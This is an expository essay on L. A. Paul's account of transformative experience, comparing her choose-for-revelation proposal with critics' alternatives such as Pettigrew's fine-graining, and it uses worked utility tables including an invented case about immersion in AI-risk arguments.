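# Choosing for revelation and other ways to decide when outcomes cannot be valued in advance

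## Why some choices cannot be valued in advance

Following the philosopher L. A. Paul, philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about most. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and others are emigrating, going to war and falling gravely ill. *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, argues that in many of life's largest decisions, the chooser wants to know what a possible future would be like for her but can learn this only by living it. Paul advises choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become.

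The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces parts of the idea to earlier work by David Lewis on what experience teaches and by Edna Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions. Ullmann-Margalit thought these decisions could not be rationally assessed because they transform the person who makes them. Whether Paul is right remains contested. Crockett's *Transformative Experience* (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists the rationality of such decisions among the field's controversies.

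### What the ordinary procedure needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, all things considered. To calculate an option's expected utility, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will come about, then adds up the products. According to the theory, a rational chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility.

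The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the method with a bet on the Super Bowl. A $100 stake on a team with an even chance either wins $105 or loses the $100. If dollars stand in for utility, the two options come out like this:

- Bet: 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5
- Don't bet: 0

So she should bet. A more cautious person might instead follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and keep her money. But maximin also requires her to value the outcomes, because she has to know that losing $100 is worse than losing nothing.

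Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, sets out the procedure Paul has in mind in four steps: value each outcome of one option, judge how probable each is, multiply each value by its probability and add the results, then do the same for every other option and choose the best. Paul allows ordinary people some approximation, ignorance and mistaken belief. But she objects to the first step, because she thinks a chooser can have no value to assign.

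### The durian and the vampire

In a talk for the website Edge, Paul gives the small example of choosing breakfast in Thailand. The menu offers ripe pineapple, which the diner has eaten and likes, and ripe durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits and others find it repulsive. Experienced chefs disagree just as widely, so a refined palate doesn't help the diner predict her own reaction. If she wants to choose by taste, she can assign a utility to the pineapple but not to the durian.

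This draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has read everything about the science of colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul calls an experience like this epistemically transformative because it teaches a person what having it is like, which they could not have learned any other way.

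Little is at stake in choosing breakfast, so a diner can flip a coin, or try durian for the sake of trying it, and Paul does not object. The stakes are much higher in the vampire case, where a person has one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All her friends have already done it, and they say life now has a meaning it never had before, which they cannot explain to a human. They know her well, but they now judge by a vampire's preferences, so it is unclear whether she should trust them. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds that the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

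Becoming a vampire is therefore also personally transformative, meaning that it changes the person's core preferences or point of view. Paul thinks the two changes are usually connected. Once someone knows what a new kind of experience is like, she can imagine situations she could not imagine before, and what she discovers by imagining them can change her values. Crockett treats the order of the changes as an open empirical question, since they might also happen in parallel. Strictly speaking, a transformative choice is a choice about whether to have an experience that is transformative in both ways.

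### Why one unknown stops the sum

De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, uses adoption to illustrate the problem. Adopting a child may be wonderful for a friend, yet I may come to regret it. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, turns the adoption case into a decision table in which a would-be parent must decide whether to apply, and the application may succeed or fail.

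| | Application succeeds | Application fails |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | ? | known |
| Don't apply | known | known |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. To choose rationally, she must work out the expected utility of each option and choose on that basis.
2. To do so, she must know her utility for every outcome in the table.
3. Her utility for becoming a parent depends on what being a parent would be like for her.
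4. Only becoming a parent can teach her what it would be like.
5. So she cannot finish the calculation before she chooses, and cannot choose rationally in this way.

Suppose 12 per cent of applications succeed. The expected utility of applying is then 0.12 × ? plus 0.88 times the utility of failing, which cannot be calculated because the utility of succeeding is unknown. Paul thinks the applicant cannot leave out the unknown term and decide on the rest. The applicant cannot foresee the outcome's subjective value, which is Paul's term for the value to a person of what living through an outcome is like. As Villiger reports her reply, that value might be so high or so low that it outweighs everything the applicant does know, including the moral worth of the result. Some critics, including Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson, find this exaggerated. They think what a life feels like dominates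 its value only for a certain sort of chooser, whom they call a "texture fetishist". Villiger sides with Paul.

Personal transformation adds a further difficulty, because the experience may radically change the values the chooser would assign to outcomes. Even with a perfect description of the outcome, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by the values she holds before the experience or those she would hold afterwards. Paul calls the combined problem "doubly serious" in a passage quoted in *Transformative Experience* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

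Critics attack the fourth premise most. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has evidence about parenthood, and Amy Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can extrapolate from babysitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul answers that anyone who already knows enough was not facing a transformative experience. That answer protects the definition, but it makes the argument's scope depend on each person's history, and it may leave fewer real cases than Paul's examples suggest. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which Villiger describes, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against a special kind of ignorance about transformative outcomes, though people could be equally bad at predicting both.

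### Which decision theory Paul attacks

Expected utility theory comes in several versions, and Paul's argument does not touch all of them. Pettigrew sorts them by two questions.

One question is whether utilities explain preferences or are derived from them. Realists hold that credences and utilities are real states of mind that explain why a person prefers one option to another. Constructivists start with the preferences. If those preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a mathematical result called a representation theorem guarantees that some credence function and some utility function will reproduce them, and the theorist takes the utilities from that utility function.

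The other question is whether the theory applies only to what someone chooses or also to how they choose it. Suppose a man hates getting wet, thinks rain is likely and doesn't mind carrying an umbrella. He takes the umbrella, but only because he always tries to dress as much like Mary Poppins as possible. He is fully rational on an evaluative reading, since he took the option with the highest expected utility, but not on a deliberative reading, because he chose it for the wrong reason.

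Paul's argument targets the version of decision theory that is both realist and deliberative, on which utilities exist in the mind and the chooser must reason from them. The argument loses its force if either assumption is dropped. Many economists work with revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose. On that theory, Villiger explains, becoming a parent is rational as long as the person's preferences obey the axioms, and she has no hidden utility to look up. On the evaluative reading, someone could resolve to have a child if it rains on her next birthday and still choose rationally, provided having the child did maximise her expected utility. Yoaav Isaacs argues that standard decision theory never required people to inspect their utilities, so a transformative choice is just a choice with a great deal of uncertainty.

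This is a good defence of decision theory, but it is close to useless as advice. An economist can wait to see what the prospective parent does, and an evaluator can judge her choice from outside, but neither gives her a way to decide. Anyone who wants a procedure to follow beforehand has to return to the version of the theory that Paul attacks.

It is also unclear whether the chooser's utility for the outcome is merely unknown or doesn't exist. Pettigrew reads the argument as purely about knowledge: the chooser has a utility for parenthood but cannot find out what it is. In her Edge talk, Paul goes further and describes the utility as "not defined". If she is right, an evaluator would have no fact to judge against and a constructivist would have no preference to start from. Paul leaned this way again in a reply to the philosopher John Collins, where she held that the agent cannot represent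 the outcome well enough to have a real preference about it. Pettigrew's own answer to Paul is that the chooser can spread credences over the values the utility might have, but this works only if there is a utility to estimate.

### Can arguments transform someone?

Ana is an invented character with a settled career. She is considering a six-month immersion in the arguments that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. She would study them mostly in the company of people who accept them. She does not know what she will believe or want by the end.

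This may not be a transformative choice in Paul's sense, because Ana will not taste a new fruit or gain a new sense. Six months of argument will mainly produce beliefs about the world, which people can convey to one another in words, unlike the taste of durian.

Philosophers count some changes of outlook as transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists ideology as one variety of transformative experience, with religious conversion as the leading example. In response to the suspicion that converts change only their beliefs, it cites Saul, whose whole way of living changed after his experience on the road to Damascus. De Cruz argues that conversion satisfies both parts of the definition because it transforms a person's system of beliefs and also changes her goals, feelings, attitudes and sense of what life means, though her personality traits stay largely the same. Saul's sudden conversion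 is not typical. Even among born-again Christians, most convert gradually, and ties of affection to members of the new group help bring the conversion about. Spending half a year among people who are already convinced looks much more like this gradual conversion than like tasting durian for the first time.

Still, Blanchard and Paul grant in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement* that someone might move from bare atheism to bare theism with almost no effect on her other beliefs, her habits or her values. They also distinguish two kinds of convert. The first grew up in a secular home and is persuaded by arguments for God's existence that she had never met before. As she sees it, she now knows more. The second may have learned no new objective information, but she has come to see the same facts in a new light and may be unable to think her way back into her earlier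 view. Only the second conversion is transformative in their sense.

That gives a test for Ana. If she ends up more worried because she has learned how companies train AI systems and what goes wrong when they do, she has learned in the ordinary way. She is closer to the transformed convert if she worries more because everything she already knew now looks different to her.

Something like the second effect occurs among readers of these arguments. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, by a journalist trained in philosophy, compares the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the rival view that AI is a normal technology. The journalist usually found it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument, but could not keep these two positions in view together, much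 as a viewer cannot see both the duck and the rabbit at once in the well-known drawing. The journalist attributes this to each position being a whole worldview, which includes values as well as evidence. However, this is one reader's report, and the reader kept switching between the two views, whereas someone who becomes a vampire cannot switch back.

Examples of people changing their lives are easier to find than examples of people changing their values. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports on Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate. Her core preferences may not have changed, since a person who has always wanted to live might leave university after coming to think extinction likely. Expected utility theory can easily account for such a decision, because a change in her credences can give a different option the highest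 expected utility even if her utilities stay the same.

The lack of a new sensation does not, however, settle the matter against Ana. Paul describes being in love as a blend of emotion, belief and desire that does not reduce to its sensory part. Pettigrew goes further and allows that a transformative experience might teach moral facts. On his reading, Paul's argument requires only that the experience teach the chooser something that she cannot learn otherwise and must know in order to know her own utilities. What it is like to live each day believing that the world may soon end is a fair candidate. Immersion might also bring awareness growth, which means coming to consider possibilities that one could not previously formulate. Villiger notes that Katie Steele and Stefánsson see transformative experience as one instance of that wider problem.

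Villiger also notes that nobody has settled at what point an experience becomes transformative. Paul suggests that reading a new kind of book may be a trivial new experience, so one book is probably not enough to be transformative. Six months of immersion plausibly is for some people and not for others, depending on whether their core preferences change and whether they could have understood the change beforehand. The religious sceptic whom Blanchard and Paul describe makes a similar distinction. He is happy to read a little natural theology now and then, but he refuses the practice and surrender that might turn him into someone he cannot now endorse.

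### Ana's numbers

Ana's case allows for a real change in her values and assumes that she cares what her future life would be like as well as whether the arguments are sound. Her utilities are invented, not taken from a survey or experiment, and are used only to compare procedures. Declining the immersion has a utility of 0, which is a baseline and not a judgment of her current life.

| What happens | Utility |
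|---|---|
| Ana declines | 0 |
| She immerses herself and ends unconvinced | −1 |
| She ends concerned, with her plans intact | +6 |
| She ends convinced and reorganises her life | −10 by her present values, +8 by the values she would then have |

If Ana ends up unconvinced, she loses a little, mostly time. Ending up concerned is the best result by her present values, since she understands something important and keeps her career. Paul's argument applies to the last row. Ana can already see that giving up her career would be a heavy loss, but she cannot imagine the convinced Ana's life from the inside, so she cannot work out the +8. On a strict reading of Paul, she cannot work out the −10 either, because even her present judgment of that life depends on what it would be like.

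Write *p*, *q* and *r* for her credences that immersion would leave her unconvinced, concerned or convinced. The expected utility of immersion is then

−1 × *p* + 6 × *q* + ? × *r*

and the question mark might be −10 or +8. Replacing one with the other moves the total by 18 × *r*. If Ana gives even a 20 per cent chance to ending up convinced, that is a swing of 3.6, easily enough to carry immersion from one side of 0 to the other.

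## Paul's proposal to choose for the sake of discovery

Paul's remedy is to keep the expected utility calculation but change what its utilities measure. The chooser asks whether she wants to discover what it would be like to be a parent, a soldier or a vampire, instead of asking what it would be like. Paul's word for this step is to "reconfigure" the decision, and Bykvist (2019) borrows it for the title of *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*. The utilities now measure revelatory value, which is the value of discovering what an experience is like and who one becomes through it, whether or not it proves pleasant.

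### The procedure

In the master's thesis *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest*, Ulusoy (2018) applies the proposal to the durian case. The diner could not put a value on tasting durian. Under the proposal, her outcomes become "I discover how durian tastes" and "I don't", and she can value both before taking a bite because neither value depends on the taste. She needs to know only that a new experience will teach her something and how much she enjoys finding things out, which she can judge from earlier new experiences.

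If the experience would also change the chooser's preferences, she has that change to discover too. Paul writes that to go ahead, you "must prefer to discover whether and how your preferences will change", and that to hold back, you must prefer not to discover this. Because going ahead may mean losing things the chooser now cares about, Paul thinks it requires a higher-order preference, that is, a preference about which preferences to have. She has to want new preferences more than she wants to keep satisfying her old ones.

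Written out as steps, the procedure looks like this.

1. List the options, the possible outcomes and the credences, exactly as before.
2. For each outcome that would transform her, the chooser asks how much she values discovering that life and the person she would be in it. Whether she would enjoy it doesn't count.
3. For each outcome that would leave her much as she is, she asks how much she values carrying on as herself.
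4. She multiplies, adds and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose Ana would become a new person only if she ended up convinced. Let *d* be the value she puts on discovering that person and *k* the value of keeping her present self.

| What happens | Utility in the ordinary sum | Value under Paul's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana declines | 0 | *k* |
| She ends unconvinced | −1 | *k* |
| She ends concerned, with her plans intact | +6 | *k* |
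| She ends convinced and reorganises her life | −10 or +8 | *d* |

Immersion is then worth (*p* + *q*) × *k* + *r* × *d*, and declining is worth *k*. Because *p*, *q* and *r* add up to 1, immersion is worth more exactly when *r* × (*d* − *k*) is above 0. As long as she has some chance of ending up convinced, that means *d* is greater than *k*. The −10 and the +8 are no longer part of the calculation, and her exact credences no longer affect which option is better. Ana can get a definite answer today by comparing *d* with *k*.

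This proposal is appealingly simple, but it ignores the chance that the transformation will happen. The choice is the same whether that chance is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. In the adoption case, the applicant should apply if she would rather discover parenthood than keep her present life, and the 12 per cent success rate makes no difference. That would be fine if applying took no time or money, but it takes both, and the new utilities don't account for either.

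Regret doesn't count against the choice either. Paul accepts that someone may regret choosing discovery, but she points out that painful experiences are revealing too, so the person was not wrong to expect to learn something. This protects the decision from criticism in hindsight, but it also means that almost nothing could show that the person chose badly.

In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) distinguishes two readings of Paul's proposal. On the strong version, discovery is the only rational basis for a transformative choice. On the weak version, it is the only rational basis for someone who wants to choose by what her future will be like, and other people may have other reasons. For example, a queen who needs an heir can rationally have a child for that reason alone. McQueen thinks Paul holds the weak version, but that Paul's emphasis on what lives are like leads readers towards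 the strong one.

Ulusoy notes that Paul, in a 2015 response to critics, declined to claim that the approach wholly succeeds. Her argument works for trying durian, but she needs a better one to recommend discovery as a reason for having a child.

### Which self to discover and which to keep

She gives that argument most fully in *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019), where she answers several critics, including the psychologist Paul Bloom. Bloom had written a dialogue between a vampire and an undecided human. The human's gut feeling is that vampires are disgusting, but the evidence is that people who become vampires love it. Gut feelings are often wrong, so why not choose whatever makes people like you happiest?

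Paul answers with the example of a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one is content afterwards, and experts predict that you would be too, that is no reason to have the operation, because it produces the contentment by altering the person who judges the outcome. More generally, if an experience itself makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not independent evidence that it was right for them. The same doubt applies to the contented vampires, even if the bite leaves their minds undamaged.

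For Paul, then, the decision is about what kind of self to be. Someone who understands the choice and accepts the bite gives up human life and concerns to discover a vampire's, while someone who understands it equally well and refuses holds on to the human ones. Paul calls both choices authentic because each person knows what she is deciding and decides on that basis. Paul's idea of authenticity differs from that of the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre in that she is mainly concerned with how people can make sense of their lives when they cannot foresee who they will become, and only secondarily with whether their actions come from a true self or from outside authority.

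The account is strongest in explaining refusal. Paul argues that a person who declines to have children may be neither timid nor obtuse, even when parents say how happy they are. Without claiming to know what parenthood is like, she may even accept that it would make her happier and still prefer to keep her current life and self, at least for now. Paul compares such people to the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy. According to Ulusoy, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes had already objected that a person content with her values can rationally keep them without asking what discovery would be worth to her. The 2019 account largely accommodates this objection by allowing a person to choose to keep her present self for its own sake.

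It also helps explain why these decisions are painful. John McCoy and Tomer Ullman, two other contributors to the symposium, imagine a machine that has to make a transformative choice without knowing the values of its outcomes. The machine lacks the same information as a person, but it presumably wouldn't agonise. They suggest that people agonise because choosing one life means giving up others without ever finding out what they would have been like. Paul takes up this suggestion and adds that we can hold someone responsible for a transformative choice without blaming her for an outcome she could not have foreseen.

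However, the 2019 account requires more of the chooser than the original proposal did. To prefer "not to be that kind of self", she must have an opinion about the new self, which she does not need in order to value discovery. A lobotomy, for instance, would presumably reveal something nobody can learn in any other way, so anyone who values discovery enough has a reason to have one. The sensible reason to refuse is what everyone already knows, from the outside, about people who have had the operation. If Paul allows that knowledge to lower *d*, then *d* includes a judgment about the life in question as well as the desire to find out, and the proposal was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

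### Can the value of a discovery be known in advance?

Bykvist accepts the proposal in the case of durian, because the diner is safe, no moral question arises, and if she is curious she may as well try it. But he objects to Paul's account of the value of a revelation. In Paul's framework this value is subjective, so the diner would have to care about what discovering the taste is like.

The feeling of coming to know how durian tastes is a strange thing to care about, and it is distinct from the taste itself. Curious people want to know the taste. Bykvist says that he doesn't care about the feeling, and he thinks many normal people don't either. He even doubts that it exists apart from the taste. Paul could insist that rational people ought to care about it, but nobody brings up children to do so. Parents encourage them to be more daring with food, which is different.

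Even if discoveries have a feeling and people care about it, a would-be parent still has to know what this particular discovery will feel like, and she hasn't made it yet. Paul might reply that discoveries all feel much alike, so earlier ones are a good guide. Bykvist, who has tried both Vegemite and parenthood, found that coming to know one was nothing like coming to know the other. Paul's own view of experience also counts against this reply, since she holds that what an experience is about can affect what it is like.

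Or Paul might reply that discoveries are alike in the respects that matter. But then the would-be parent could reason the same way about parenthood. She may already have experienced sleepless nights, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable. If she can extrapolate from those, she can put a rough value on being a parent and doesn't need to appeal to revelatory value.

This is the most damaging objection to the proposal as Paul first stated it. Either the value of the discovery is unknown, just as the value of the experience was, or the chooser could have valued the experience without Paul's proposal. Paul seems to concede part of this objection. According to Ulusoy, she acknowledged in 2015 that when the values of a future life are unknown, what the revelation will be like is also uncertain. Her 2019 reply to Bykvist does not address the dilemma.

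Bykvist himself suggests avoiding the problem by setting aside how discovering feels. Revelatory value could depend instead on how much a person wants to know. People may want to know how durian tastes because they think they will probably like it, because they hope to impress their friends, or because they collect tastes for their own sake. A person can know beforehand how much she wants to find out. But discovery then becomes one ordinary value among the others she cares about, and there is no longer any reason to redescribe the decision around it.

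Paul's proposal also conflicts with her own argument that the unknown value of parenthood might outweigh everything the chooser knows. Villiger points out that it might equally outweigh the value of discovery, and that nobody has given a reason why it couldn't. Antti Kauppinen, whom Ulusoy cites, raises much the same worry, that bad outcomes might matter far more than the satisfaction of finding out.

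If finding out is worth 3 to Ana and the convinced life might turn out to be worth −100, her curiosity does little to settle whether she should choose that life. Paul can reply that the life's own value no longer appears in the reconfigured decision table. That is true, but Ana would still have to live the life, and rewriting the table gives her no reason to stop caring how it goes.

### Frivolous reasons for grave choices

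Wanting to know how durian tastes is a good reason to try it, but wanting to know how it feels to fight sounds like a frivolous and self-absorbed reason to join a war. Bykvist thinks most large decisions are like joining the war. A war may be unjust, vampires need blood, and a new child may begin a new branch of a family, with consequences for the child, the relatives and the climate. He reads Paul as confining her proposal to cases where such considerations can be put aside, and he doubts that there are many of them.

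Paul rejects that reading. She wants moral values to shape who we become, and says she never meant to exclude them, but she argues that they often fail to settle the choice. For example, a man blind from birth might be able to have an operation that gives him sight. He could then watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose much of his skill at getting about by hearing and bodily sense, and his new vision would not make up for it. Moral principles don't determine which life he should choose. If he agonises, it is because he cannot tell which life he would prefer.

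She also takes on the label "texture fetishist". Bykvist explains the label by imagining a crystal ball that shows a man exactly how happy and how rich he would be as a father, what would become of his career and how the child would fare. A texture fetishist would still be unable to decide, because he wouldn't know exactly what it would all feel like. Bykvist thinks such people are rare, and that rationality doesn't require anyone to become one.

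Paul answers that caring about how a life feels may well be an indulgence when a choice is easy, but when a choice requires sacrifice, a person wants to know what she would give up and what she would gain. Paul also denies that human beings can neatly separate how a life feels from the other facts about it. A mother who puts aside an important work project to read to her toddler finds the reading valuable partly because of what it is like to love this child. Before she had the child, she could have known that parents do this, but not how much she would value the reading compared with the project.

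This is a good defence of caring what a life is like, but it rather works against choosing for the sake of discovery. The blind man wants to know whether the sunsets would be worth the lost skills. Under Paul's procedure, he learns only whether he is curious enough to choose sight. The more it matters to him whether the sunsets would be worth it, the less his curiosity can substitute for an answer.

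The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a reply for Paul to the objection that choosing for discovery is frivolous. A person who has a child purely out of self-interest also disregards the child, so the fault may lie in ignoring other people and have little to do with discovery. That seems right, but the chooser still needs a way to take other people into account.

### What the chooser is already committed to

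McQueen looks for a reason to choose in a person's practical identity, meaning the values, preferences, social roles and commitments that the person has and endorses. Her example is Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her. Under Paul's proposal, she asks whether she values new experiences and discovering how they change her. McQueen thinks Julia has a better way to decide. She values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, so she already has good reason to go, whatever the work turns out to be like.

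We often decide in this way. If a friend's mother has just died, we skip the football match to keep him company, without first imagining the two evenings and comparing them. In extreme cases a commitment leaves only one option open. McQueen borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other.

One difficulty is that the experience may change the identity on which the decision rests. Julia might come home from Syria no longer wanting to be a doctor. McQueen replies that this matters only to someone trying to satisfy her future preferences. A person who wants to act with integrity wants her choice to express what she cares about now. The reply is fair, but it gives priority to present values, and the problem Paul raised was that a chooser might have no good reason to do so.

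McQueen's moral objection is harder to answer. People affected by a choice can reasonably expect a reason that takes account of them, such as love or the wish to care for someone. "To find out what it would be like" is not such a reason, whether it is given to a spouse who asks "Why did you marry me?" or to a child who asks why she was born. Shupe, another critic, makes a related point about parents deciding whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, a device that provides a sense of hearing. He argues that the parents should give most weight to what life with the implant would be like for the child, and that their own taste for revelation is irrelevant. McQueen extends the worry to choices that seem to be only about oneself, because a change of career or country also affects the people one loves.

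McQueen leaves some room for discovery. If a woman wants to become a soldier only because she wants to know what battle is like, she can choose for that reason, though we may think it lacks depth. Discovery can also break a tie. Someone who values family life, but also travelling and being alone, may have good reasons both to have a child and not to, because her identity supports either choice. A wish to find out can then properly decide the matter. Resilience, the ability to cope well with whatever happens, can also decide it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan recommends developing resilience because nobody can foresee these outcomes.

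### One taste, many discoveries

So far the choice has been between one new life and the present one. Many people have to choose between several new lives, and the proposal handles that choice less well. It requires the chooser to know that the experience will teach her something and that she likes learning such things. Ulusoy argues that both are as true of vegemite as of durian, so they give her no reason to try one before the other. And if she does like novelty, it is hard to see how she could rationally turn either down.

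Adding a higher-order preference doesn't help much. Suppose someone is tired of her life and wants different preferences. She has a reason to change something, but she could have a child or move abroad, and her wish for change gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Ulusoy also thinks the comparison with staying put is obscure, because the chooser has to weigh the value of an unknown life against the satisfaction of her current preferences.

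Paul says that people sometimes have to choose "to discover one kind of life over another", but she doesn't explain how they should choose. The best answer on her behalf is that curiosity is usually selective. Many people want to know what it is like to live in Antarctica but not what it is like to live in prison. If revelatory value is how much someone wants to know, it can differ from one life to the next, and Ulusoy's objection is weaker. But people are curious about Antarctica because of what they have heard about it. How curious they are about a life also reflects how interesting they find it, which is a poor guide to whether they should live it.

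According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Agnes Callard makes the same complaint as Ulusoy and offers an alternative based on aspiration. Someone who sets out to become a wine connoisseur has only a dim idea of what she hopes to appreciate, but she is aiming at wine and not at chess, and she can act on this provisional reason until she understands the real one. Aspiration therefore has the direction that a general taste for discovery lacks. But it requires the chooser to be aiming at something already, and Ana doesn't aspire to be convinced that AI may kill everyone.

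### Ana among the worried, the sceptics and the sect

Ana could instead spend her six months immersed among AI risk sceptics and come out committed to rebutting people who worry about the risk, or she could join a sect. Either might make her a person she cannot now foresee. In this example, *k* is 0, each new self has a discovery value of 3, and the chances of transformation are invented.

| Where Ana spends six months | Chance that it transforms her | Value of the discovery | Total |
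|---|---|---|---|
| Among people worried about AI | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Among AI risk sceptics | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| In a sect | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| At home | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All three score higher than staying at home, and the sect scores highest by a wide margin. Her credences made no difference when she compared immersion with declining, but now they skew the ranking badly, because a group scores higher the better it is at changing its recruits.

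Selective curiosity can change this particular result. If Ana cares much less about discovering herself as a sect member, say 0.5 instead of 3, the sect's total falls to 0.3 and immersion among the worried comes first. But she needs a reason to care less. She may think the sect's doctrines are probably false and the arguments about AI might be true. That is an excellent reason, but it has nothing to do with wanting to discover who she will become. If she merely finds the worriers more intriguing, a sufficiently charismatic sect could come first again.

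The soundness of the arguments doesn't affect the calculation either. Whether the case for AI risk is sound or contains a mistake that nobody in the group has noticed, Ana could be just as likely to be convinced and just as curious, in which case she would get the same recommendation.

This also weakens Paul's defence of refusal in Ana's case. A person who decides to stay childless need not be missing any fact about the world except what parenthood is like. But if the arguments are sound and Ana declines to study them, she may remain ignorant of a danger to herself and other people. Paul gives her a good answer to friends who say she would be happier convinced, but not to a friend who says she is avoiding evidence. Learning whether the arguments are true may also be valuable in itself, however it changes her.

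McQueen uses discovery more modestly, as a tie-breaker, and this suits Ana better. She could first consider what her commitments require, who depends on her career and how good the arguments seem from the outside. If she were still evenly torn, wanting to find out would be a reasonable ground for going. But to know that she was evenly torn, she would need at least a rough value for the life in the last row of her table, and she can't get one from her curiosity.

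## Describing outcomes by how much one will value them

Several of Paul's critics think that ordinary evidence can give Ana at least a rough value for the life of a convert, though her curiosity can't. They accept that nobody knows what a transformative experience is like before having it, but they deny that a chooser needs to know. To calculate an expected utility, she needs a number for how much she values each outcome, and she can form an opinion about that number even if she can't imagine the outcome.

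Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, defend this view by separating what an experience is like from how much someone values it. They suppose that Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, prefers the taste of sugar to the taste of salt, while her prison guard prefers salt. The two may have exactly the same sensations and still value them differently, so someone can know how valuable an experience is without knowing what it is like. Most people do not know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but they can be confident that they would hate it.

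Dougherty et al. also think that Paul's argument, if it worked, would rule out far too much. Suppose Mary gets out and is asked on a date, which has a small chance of eventually leading to parenthood. The utility of parenthood then belongs in her calculation, and if she can't assign it, she can't rationally decide about the date either. Almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience, so decision theory would be useless for almost all of them. Paul has since narrowed her argument to choices with high stakes. This excludes trying durian, but a first date could still lead to parenthood.

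### Splitting the unknown outcome

Someone who isn't sure whether an adoption agency will accept her can still decide whether to apply by giving a credence to acceptance and another to rejection. Pettigrew proposes that she treat uncertainty about her own utilities in the same way. His method, fine-graining, splits an outcome of unknown utility, such as becoming a parent, into several outcomes, each with a stated utility, and gives each a credence.

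1. Find the outcome with the question mark, which here is becoming a parent.
2. List the utilities it might turn out to have, say −12, 3 and 10.
3. Replace the single outcome with three: becoming a parent and valuing it at −12, becoming a parent and valuing it at 3, and becoming a parent and valuing it at 10.
4. Use the available evidence to give each of the three a credence.
5. Multiply, add and compare, as in any other decision.

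The question mark disappears because the description of each new outcome includes its utility. Suppose *A* is an act, *S* is a state of the world, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the utility functions the chooser might have. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, then adopts this rule for each of them:

*u*(*A* and *S* and "my utility function is *u*₁") = *u*₁(*A* and *S*)

She can write the list without imagining any experiences, because possible utilities are just numbers. It is an empirical question which number is right, and she can collect evidence about it.

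To get credences for the adoption case, Pettigrew imagines that parents fall into three groups. The first values parenthood above every other experience in their lives. The second values it, but no more than reciprocated love, close friendship or success at work. The third wishes they had never become parents. For simplicity, he also supposes that the application is certain to succeed.

| Utility of being a parent | Credence | Contribution to the total |
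|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.3 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Pettigrew doesn't give a utility for staying childless. If it is 0, the would-be parent should not apply, even though seven parents in ten are glad to have had children. The unhappy minority lose more in total than the others gain.

Unlike Paul's procedure, this one takes account of how likely the application is to succeed and what is lost if it fails. Suppose parenthood has an expected utility of +0.8 instead, the chance of success is 12 per cent, and a failed application wastes time and money worth 0.2. Applying is then worth 0.12 × 0.8 − 0.88 × 0.2, or about −0.08, so the applicant should not apply. If the chance of success were 90 per cent, she should.

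Pettigrew notes that where Paul replaces the ordinary utilities with revelatory ones, he keeps them and increases the number of possible states.

Fine-graining also lets a chooser account for Paul's worry about overwhelming values. If she thinks parenthood might be as bad as −100, she can add that value to her list. It contributes −1 to the total if her credence in it is 0.01, and −10 if her credence is 0.1. The mere possibility of a terrible outcome no longer stops the calculation, because its effect depends on how likely she thinks it is. But she has to end the list somewhere, and the method doesn't determine where.

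It is harder to put what parents say on the applicant's own scale. Parents say that having children was the best thing they ever did, or that they miss their old lives, but they don't report utilities. A 10 is useful to the applicant only if it is on the same scale as the number she gives her career. Pettigrew's description of the three groups suggests how she might do this. She already has some idea how much she values love, friendship and work, so she can place parenthood above or below them. But parents may have changed their minds about those things too, so "better than my career" may mean less coming from a parent than it would from her.

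Higher-order outcomes, like the three in the table, are described by how much the chooser will value them, not by what they are like. Similar terms have other meanings in this debate. Paul requires a higher-order preference of someone who chooses discovery, and Pettigrew uses second-order utilities to measure how much a person values having certain values. For example, someone may now value caring more about friends than about family, and come to value the reverse after adopting. Neither term refers to splitting outcomes, which Pettigrew first called a "redescription strategy" and later fine-graining.

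### Where the credences come from

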